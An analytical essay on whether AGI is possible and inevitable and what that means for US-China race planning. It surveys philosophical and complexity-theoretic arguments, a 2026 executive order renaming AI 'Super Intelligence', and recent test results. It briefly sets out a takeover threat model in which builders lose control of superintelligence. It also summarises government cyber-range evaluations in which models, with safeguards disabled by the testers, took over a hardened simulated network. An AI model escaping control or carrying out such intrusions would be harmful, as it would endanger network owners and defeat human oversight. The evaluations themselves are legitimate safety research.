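# Is AGI Achievable and Inevitable? The Disagreement Behind Arms-Race Planning

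## The five claims behind planning for an AGI race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Companies in the United States and China have declared it their goal, and some analysts treat it as the prize in a contest between the two states. Whether such a prize exists is disputed. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that no one knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible. The essay traces the present race to the worry that AGI might be possible and that whoever gets it first might gain a permanent advantage. That worry has led to calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and for military preemption to keep anyone from building it.

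The reasoning of a planner who wants to race is short. AGI is coming; the first state to have it wins; the rival is after it; so we must get there first or stop them. Written out as premises, this contains five claims, because "AGI is coming" covers three different things:

1. **Possibility.** People can build AGI, in principle or with methods now in sight.
2. **Timing.** AGI will arrive within the period that planners plan for.
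3. **Inevitability.** Someone will build AGI whatever any government or company decides, or at least will do so unless the main actors agree to stop.
4. **Advantage.** The first state to have AGI, or the superintelligence that may follow it, gains a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to dominate all rivals and keep them from catching up.
5. **Rival.** The other side is already trying to get to AGI first.

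None of these claims follows from the one before it. For example, AGI could be possible but not arrive soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), in its survey of expert opinion, quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who once said with 95% confidence that superhuman AI was between 5 and 20 years away. For a ministry that plans ten years ahead, the timing claim would be true if superhuman AI arrived in 5 years and false if it took 20, but the possibility claim would be true in both cases.

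AGI could be near without being inevitable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The sponsors would have little reason to propose this unless they thought superintelligence might be close, and no reason if they thought it unstoppable. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed the bill among calls for a pause from both industry and government. The bill is not evidence that a ban would work.

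Even if AGI is certain to arrive, its arrival does not by itself give anyone a lasting advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe two schools of thought that expect very capable AI but no winner. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over some or most human work but will not produce military technology that lets one state prevail over the rest. The "extinction doctrine" holds that superintelligence will arrive much as those racing to build it expect, but that everyone, including its builder, will then lose control of it.

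Lastly, the advantage claim could be true and the rival claim false, because the rival may not believe in the advantage. A government that thinks AGI is distant might put its money into factory robots instead. Evidence about companies does not settle what a government believes. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has made AGI the firm's primary objective, but this is weaker evidence about the Chinese state than about Alibaba.

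### What the advantage claim assumes

The advantage claim has the most steps of the five. Amadori and colleagues call the racer's outlook the "dominance doctrine" and describe how its proponents expect the advantage to arise. AI systems first take over most AI research, so that the number and talent of human researchers no longer limit the pace. Shortages of computing power or energy may then ease too, because AI can help design faster and more efficient chips. The leader's advantage grows, and it uses that advantage to develop new weapons and defences, such as missile defence good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force. This sequence assumes that the leader keeps control of its own AI systems, which the extinction doctrine disputes.

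The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's keeps growing only if the leader's growth rate rises as its capability rises. If the AI capability of two states, on some agreed scale, grows exponentially at the same rate *g*, and the follower runs a time *L* behind the leader, the ratio stays constant at *e*^(*gL*). Faster growth makes that constant ratio larger. With a lag of six months, the leader is about 1.4 times ahead if capability doubles every year and 64 times ahead if it doubles every month.

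The advantage claim depends on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves the AI that comes after it. Some of the claim's best-known proponents state this condition explicitly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, holds that a lead of mere months could be decisive *if* there is a rapid intelligence explosion. Evidence that AGI is near does not show that such an explosion will happen.

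### How the definition changes the answer

Whether AGI will arrive depends on how it is defined, and writers define it differently. Amadori and colleagues describe AGI as systems that can automate most tasks performed by humans. Read literally, that includes nursing and plumbing, so AGI would require capable robots. The Dispatch defines it as performance at or above expert level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. This is stricter than the definition at the head of this section because it requires the performance of experts rather than capable people, but looser because "a wide range" can exclude many tasks. A system that outdid specialists at mathematics and programming but could not run a small office for a month might meet The Dispatch's definition but not Amadori and colleagues'. Some people argue that, on a lenient reading, AGI already exists.

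Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the wording of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that Amadori and colleagues quote. The Dispatch defines it as "more capable than every human at, well, everything", so a system wouldn't qualify if any person still did better at even one task. Amadori and colleagues mention an even higher bar, an AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

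Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, which must be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not the AI counts as AGI. A collection of specialised systems might have such an effect, but an AGI that was very expensive to run, or that the law kept out of most workplaces, might not have it for decades. Observers could confirm the effect only some time after it had begun, so transformative AI is an awkward finishing line for a race.

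These differences matter to the racer's argument because it is easy to prove one claim with one definition and the next claim with another. On a lenient definition, the timing claim is easy to support and may already be true. But if AGI in that sense exists today, it hasn't given any state dominance over the others, so the advantage claim looks weak. On a strict definition, or with superintelligence in place of AGI, the advantage claim is more plausible, but the timing claim needs a new argument. A planner who relies on both claims must also assume that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence. The Dispatch gives the usual reason for assuming this, which is that systems at the level of AGI could in theory modify their own algorithms and architectures. That is a conjecture about what AGI would do and isn't part of any definition of AGI.

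### Strong and weak inevitability

"Inevitable" also has two senses. In the strong sense, someone will build AGI no matter what any government or company decides. In the weak sense, AGI will arrive unless the main actors agree not to build it.

The strong form is very hard to defend because it has to hold under every policy governments might adopt, including untried ones such as a joint American and Chinese ban with data centre inspections. The weak form is only a prediction about what happens without an agreement. A campaigner for a treaty can accept it, and probably should, since there would be less need for the treaty if AGI were not coming by default.

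The racer's own plan is also hard to reconcile with the strong form. Anyone who says "get there first or stop them" assumes that a determined government can stop an AGI project, by sabotage if need be. Aschenbrenner assumes something similar. Once the United States is clearly winning, he would have it offer China and other adversaries a deal that includes a nonproliferation regime, which would make no sense if nobody could withhold the technology. AGI still arrives in this scenario, but it arrives because the winner chose to build it and could prevent the others from doing so.

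A call to race does not depend on either form of inevitability if the rival claim holds. Suppose AGI would take a decade of ruinously expensive work and nearly every state would prefer not to attempt it, so that AGI is not inevitable in either sense. Now suppose one rival is doing the work anyway. Its project may well run out of money, or new leaders may cancel it, but a planner cannot count on that. If the project has a fair chance of success, and success would be decisive, the planner has a reason to get there first or to stop it. Showing that AGI is avoidable therefore does not refute the case for racing. Doubt about the rival claim weakens that case more, because without a rival it rests on the weak form of inevitability (if we do not build it, someone eventually will), which leaves time to seek an agreement.

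### "Super Intelligence" in American official usage

Since the autumn of 2026, a change in terminology has been a further source of confusion for anyone reading American documents for evidence about these claims. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory material, while existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old one.

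The order uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which sets no threshold of ability. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, so even a spam filter qualifies. The order's preamble describes frontier systems that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but the definition doesn't require this. The name comes from a poll of Trump's social media followers rather than a technical finding. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super" over "superior" intelligence, and that the order cites no other consultation. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the phrase was already a term of art, and *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the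 Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a proper legal definition for Congress, and that period ended on 28 November. No draft appears to have become public. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still described the borrowed definition as the one in effect. Kratsios may have submitted a draft that the White House has not released, but it would only be a proposal. Representative Ted Lieu has predicted that Congress will reserve "SI" for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

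Official names can mislead. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported in October on a body whose name suggests that it deals with machines that surpass humanity, but Giella mentions its recent guidance on AI compliance. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the federal standards institute's general AI page, published nine years ago and since retitled. The State Department now uses the term in emails, speeches and job titles but has left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. The old and new terms therefore appear together. Giella found a department web page that announces a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

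The most likely mistake is to read a statement about AI in general as a statement about superintelligence. Wiley Rein reports that Kratsios, speaking to the UN Security Council in September, praised the opportunities in "SI" and argued against new international structures that could constrain innovation. Someone who took "SI" literally would conclude that the United States had rejected international control of superintelligence in particular. A reader in Beijing could misread any American promise to lead the world in "SI" the same way, and it would then seem to confirm the rival claim officially. Trump has played on the double meaning, remarking on 4 December that "sometimes it might be too super". In federal documents after 29 September 2026, "SI" is therefore best read as "AI" unless the text specifies a level of ability.

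### Which evidence bears on which claim

Official documents are evidence mainly for the rival claim and to some extent for inevitability. They cannot show that AGI is possible, and a good test result cannot show what a foreign government intends.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Theoretical arguments; tests of current systems | Government plans to build AGI |
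| Timing | Trends in test results, computing power and spending; AI's contribution to AI research; surveys and forecasts | Proof that AGI is possible in principle |
| Inevitability | Historical cases of technologies that states pursued, restrained or abandoned; agreements and their enforcement | Forecasts that assume no one intervenes |
| Advantage | Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research; how fast followers catch up; models of races | Early arrival of AGI |
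| Rival | The rival state's documents, budgets and conduct | Statements by its companies; the name "Super Intelligence" |

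## Theoretical arguments that AGI is possible or impossible

The main argument that people could build general intelligence in a machine is that human brains already have it. The brain is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else, and evolution produced it from ordinary matter without foresight. No known law of nature limits general intelligence to living tissue, so a machine should be able to have it too. A perpetual motion machine, by contrast, would break the laws of thermodynamics, so a defence ministry can safely ignore a rival's plan to build one.

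The mathematician Alan Turing defended the possibility of thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), mostly by answering nine objections, and admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument. He also proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes part of Turing's answer as a prediction that a chatbot would pass the test by 2000. None did, but the missed date did not weaken his replies to the objections.

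### The argument from the brain

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the argument into explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

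Several of these words have special meanings. A machine is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Emulating the brain means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a somewhat lower standard than AGI. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops us from using a capacity we have, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

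Biology supports the first premise, since every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense. One can still reject it by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this strong version of it but does not regard the matter as settled. The third premise is close to true by definition.

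The second premise is the weakest. It is about what people will actually be able to do, but Chalmers supports it partly by saying that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as we like, which is a claim about what is possible in principle. Simulating every molecule in a brain might be possible in that sense and still require more hardware than anyone will ever have. He also cites the steady growth of neuroscience, which is a reasonable ground for optimism but does not guarantee that the work will be finished within any particular century.

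Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. We can't infer from our own existence how often evolution produces intelligence, because anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could get AGI by rerunning something like evolution on computers. It doesn't count against brain emulation, because copying a brain doesn't require repeating the history that led to it.

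These arguments give planners enough reason to take AGI seriously as a physical possibility, but much less reason to expect it to provide a decisive advantage. As Chalmers notes, making a brain emulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent, so emulation alone would reach human-level intelligence but not exceed it. Emulated brains running on fast hardware or in large groups might help find a method that goes further, but that is an additional step.

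### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that human thought exceeds what any computer can do. Gödel showed how to take any formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose rules a computer could apply, and construct a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the statement, so the statement is true.

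Lucas argued that a theorem-proving computer is equivalent to a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true statement it cannot prove. He held that a human mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the statement is true. He concluded that the mathematician is not that computer, and that the same reasoning applies to every other computer.

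The mathematician cannot know that the statement is true without knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional as well. Nobody could check the consistency of a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind, and people do sometimes hold inconsistent beliefs. Turing had already made a similar reply in 1950, arguing that the theorem limits any particular machine but that nobody has shown that human intellects are free of such limits.

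Penrose's own wording leaves the same gap. The online essay *Paradigms for computation* quotes his conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find mathematical truth. That conclusion allows for a sound procedure that nobody can know to be sound. It also allows for one that is usually right but occasionally wrong, which is how most people would describe mathematicians.

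Even if Lucas and Penrose were right that digital computers lack a certain kind of mathematical insight, it is hard to name a military task that depends on it. Writing an exploit or designing a missile does not require recognising the truth of Gödel statements. Penrose also thinks the brain gets this insight from quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then try to build artificial systems that use the same processes. A planner who believed Penrose would therefore shift some attention from a rival's data centres to its physics laboratories.

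### Skill, context and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his objection on phenomenology, the study of first-person experience. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people, such as experienced drivers or nurses, see what a situation calls for without consulting rules. A programmer who wanted to reproduce this skill would have to write down the relevant facts and then the rules for deciding which facts are relevant. But which rule applies depends on the context, so the programmer would need more rules to interpret the context, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and grow up in a shared way of life, all of which computers lack.

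This was a strong argument against the AI of its day, which consisted largely of hand-written rules and symbols. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights in response to examples and don't need hand-written rules. Chalmers points out that Dreyfus himself allowed that the brain may be a mechanical system that works in roughly this way. Only experiment can settle the remaining claim, that a system needs a body and a human life to acquire human skills.

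If Dreyfus is right that human intelligence depends on having a body, a planner should expect AI to be uneven. It would do well at tasks that need little context or whose context is already written down, such as mathematics and much programming, and badly on a factory floor or in a tense negotiation. Such a system would not be AGI, but it might still be very good at finding weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so the argument is less reassuring than it first seems.

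John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) holds that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagined himself shut in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He looks up the shapes of the characters and copies out the shapes that the book prescribes. His replies convince people outside that he is fluent, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this. Ned Block made a related argument that a system could reproduce our behaviour without being intelligent.

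Philosophers still disagree about whether to look for understanding only in Searle himself, or whether the whole system of man, book and room might have it. Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so he grants the capability and disputes only whether there is understanding behind it. Chalmers therefore sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A planner doesn't need to take a side, because an attack on a power grid does the same damage whether or not the system that planned it understood what a power grid is.

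### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their two main premises are that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run inside a computer. A complex system, in their sense, keeps changing in character, takes in energy from outside and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that data about its past are therefore never a representative sample of its future, so a model that fits the data will eventually fail.

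This argument has some merit, because a conversation can go in directions that no earlier one took, and a model trained on earlier conversations may handle them badly. But the second premise conflates predicting exactly what a system will do with simulating behaviour like the system's. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain in a given town two months from now, because small errors grow, yet their models produce storms that behave much like real ones. Emulation in Chalmers's sense requires only that kind of similarity, not a forecast of what a particular person will do next.

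Landgrebe and Smith could answer that meteorologists have equations for the atmosphere, while nobody has them for the mind. That is a fair objection to emulation but a weaker one to other routes to AGI. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and developers train neural networks without starting from a theory of the mind. To exclude those routes, the argument must also assume that only a faithful model of the human system could be generally intelligent. Humans are the one known example of general intelligence, but one example can't show that there is no other way to achieve it.

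If the argument were sound, AGI would be impossible at any level of spending, and a race to build it would waste both sides' resources. Competition over narrower systems would continue, because the argument does not rule out AI that works within well-defined tasks.

### The proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Other sceptics accept that a suitable program could exist but doubt that anyone can find it or run it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 2000 that human-level thought requires solving the frame problem, that is, working out which of one's beliefs an event changes. In its general form this problem is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the problem's size that no computer could finish large cases. But Guerzhoy observes that Fodor does not claim that people always solve it exactly. If people get by with rough solutions, machines might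 too.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) develop this type of argument further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they offer a formal proof. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which implies that an algorithm with human-like behaviour exists, since people already run one. But they deny that anyone can find such an algorithm from data in a feasible amount of time. They therefore accept that AGI is possible in principle, but not with currently foreseeable methods.

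Their proof concerns a task they call AI-by-Learning. A fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, draws as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it, *b*, and both are strings of zeros and ones. The situations are up to *n* bits long. Out of the set *B* of all possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains those that a human might display in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

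Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour in a randomly drawn situation is human-like. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. For example, if behaviours are 10 bits long and 16 of the 1,024 possible behaviours would be human-like in a given situation, a guess succeeds one time in 64. The program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(*n*), and Dr. Ingenia only has to find such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both quantities may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

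These terms strongly favour Dr. Ingenia. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any existing or future learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The program may also run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these idealisations to obtain a lower bound on the task's difficulty. If the task is hopeless for Dr. Ingenia, it should be even harder for real engineers with messy data.

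They conclude that no method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. At a billion steps per second, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a thousandth of a second when *n* = 100, while one that needs 2^*n* steps takes about 40 trillion years.

The proof works by contradiction and uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and the task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size, however slow, predicts it noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard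 as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This result implies that no fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its samples to this method, with *x* in the role of the situation and *y* in the role of the behaviour.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
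4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, each run finds a better-than-chance program with probability at least 1/*n*^*d*. The probability that *n*^(*d*+1) runs all fail is then at most *e*^(−*n*), and that number of runs is still polynomial. When no program beats chance, no run can find one. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast, almost always correct method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

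The contradiction depends on the unproven assumption that no fast method, even a randomised one, solves NP-hard problems. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe it, so it is not the weak point of the argument.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that any system engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys". They extend this conclusion to individual broad abilities, such as language and reasoning. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could build the pieces and put them together in feasible time, they would have a feasible way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

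### The objection to the proof

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second of the four steps is flawed because *D* stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the arbitrary data that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, in which case step 2 fails. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from *every* such distribution, which is roughly what computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

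Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes that people look at have a regular structure of edges, surfaces and objects. Such structure can make a hard problem easy. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once is NP-complete in general, but easy when each condition involves only two variables. To show that human behaviour is unlearnable, one would have to show that learning it is still hard given its particular structure.

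Guerzhoy also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out things computers already do. Nothing in it depends on the data coming from humans, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The same reasoning would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. Someone might reply that the networks succeeded at a task that really is intractable in general, so Guerzhoy adds an example that is clearly tractable, learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

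The theorem's low bar, doing better than chance, adds to the difficulty. A random string of characters is almost never something a person would say, so a chatbot whose replies are human-like even one time in a hundred beats chance by a wide margin. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that rigorous tests reveal large differences between AI systems and people, but a system can differ greatly from people and still do better than chance. A better answer available to them is that the theorem allows success in simple situations and excludes it only as situations become more complex. That answer is consistent, but it depends on the theorem applying to human data.

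Repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Showing that some part of human behaviour is provably unlearnable would not necessarily be enough. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key, but people can't either, so this failure doesn't rule out general intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for all possible data, but one that suits the data at hand can succeed where a blind search would fail. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suits images.

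The objection defeats the proof as it stands. It does not show that AGI is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. His critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original.

Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem might not apply to AGI, because it is about behaving like humans, whereas AGI is about doing tasks at least as well as they do. The best chess programs, for example, play much better than people without playing like them. The proof would still work if *B*ₛ were redefined as the set of competent behaviours instead of human-like ones, but Guerzhoy's objection would still apply too. The theorem also assumes that Dr. Ingenia receives only samples. It leaves out the information a program can gain by trial and error, such as by playing against itself or checking whether its code runs, and the information a team can gain by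 scanning brains.

A theorem ruling out all of these routes to AGI would reassure a cautious government. It would apply equally to rivals, so there would be no reason to race for AGI or to sabotage anyone else's project.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy argues against any such theorem from the fact that humans evolved. If the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language, and if producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. A simpler explanation than either is that the task was never intractable. The argument does not apply to the narrower theorem about AI-by-Learning, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. But it is evidence against the wider conclusion that nobody could feasibly produce a human-level mind by any means.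 Like Chalmers's evolutionary argument, it is open to the objection that evolution may have been lucky.

### From possible to built

None of the objections shows that AGI is impossible, and the argument from the brain gives good reason to think it possible in principle, but it doesn't establish how soon AGI could arrive. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based both estimates on his judgement that the main obstacle was software and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms, not on the premises of his argument. The statistician I. J. Good, whose reasoning about machines that design better machines Chalmers largely accepts, had expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000.

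Theoretical arguments also cannot be used to estimate what AGI would cost. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of a problem, but a budget depends on the work required at a particular size. A method that needs *n*^10 steps is tractable by definition, yet when *n* is 1,000, a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 30,000 years to run it. An exponential method that needs 2^*n* steps is practical when *n* is 30, because it takes only about a billion steps. The evolutionary argument does not help estimate a budget either, because evolution took place across a whole planet over billions of years.

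Theory cannot show that anyone will build AGI. Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, which include a decision not to proceed and active prevention by others. A treaty or a successful sabotage campaign would count as a defeater. He kept this condition in his reply to 26 commentaries on his article (Chalmers 2012). The argument from the brain therefore does not support the strong claim that AGI will arrive whatever governments decide. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to insist that anyone who calls success inevitable must show that a feasible method exists, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. He expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a proof that such a system is possible.

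## What tests of current systems show

The demonstration that Guerzhoy expects would show up in tests of current systems, and the 2026 results are very uneven. AI helped solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, and two models broke into a simulated company network that its builders had expected to hold for much longer. In the same few weeks, a research group gave six leading models work from its own office, and none did any of it to the standard the group expects of its staff.

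### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. A smooth function called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes lie below a number *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the estimate's error never grows much faster than √*x*. For example, about 37.6 billion primes lie below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

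On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A day later the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

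1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof. For two of these checkers there is also a mathematical proof, which takes standard set theory for granted, that they never let a faulty argument through.

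The proof is therefore correct, but it is unclear how much of it to credit to the AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and found the real setting where the same tricks might work. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude proposed how long a chain of transformations the argument needed, and Alpöge expected the answer to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

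According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, this result seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent ones. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that the magazine contrasted it with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is thus strong evidence about what a specialist and a model can do together, but the 377 lesser results are better evidence about what AI can do alone. A government may not care much about the difference, since it could hire the specialists too, but AGI is defined by the AI's own abilities.

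This proof is harder for sceptics to dismiss than earlier AI proofs, where they could say the models had solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for machines. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that people had named this problem as a warning sign for decades. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. Yudkowsky also infers that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

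That condition matters because mathematics is unusually easy to test. Lean can check a proof no matter how strange it is. According to Quanta Magazine, experts cannot make sense of the outline that Alpöge published, and one said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. No program like Lean exists for military plans or economic policies, and one of that length would be useless to a government that could not check it.

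### A hardened network and a simulated body

Cyberattacks are also easy to score, because an attacker either gets control of the target or doesn't. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range.

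The range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately weak path for the model to find, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
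|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Even so, the models went from no successes to succeeding in every completed run within only a few generations, and a capability like this matters to a defence ministry whether or not the system counts as AGI.

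Dreyfus's argument about bodies implies that current systems should fail at physical tasks. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tested this in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) by giving general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and setting them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Dreyfus would have been surprised that a system with no body of its own did so well, but a nurse or a plumber needs to succeed far more often, and real rooms are harder to work in than simulated ones. These models clearly do not yet meet a definition of AGI that includes physical work, such as Amadori and colleagues'.

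### Ordinary work and easy questions

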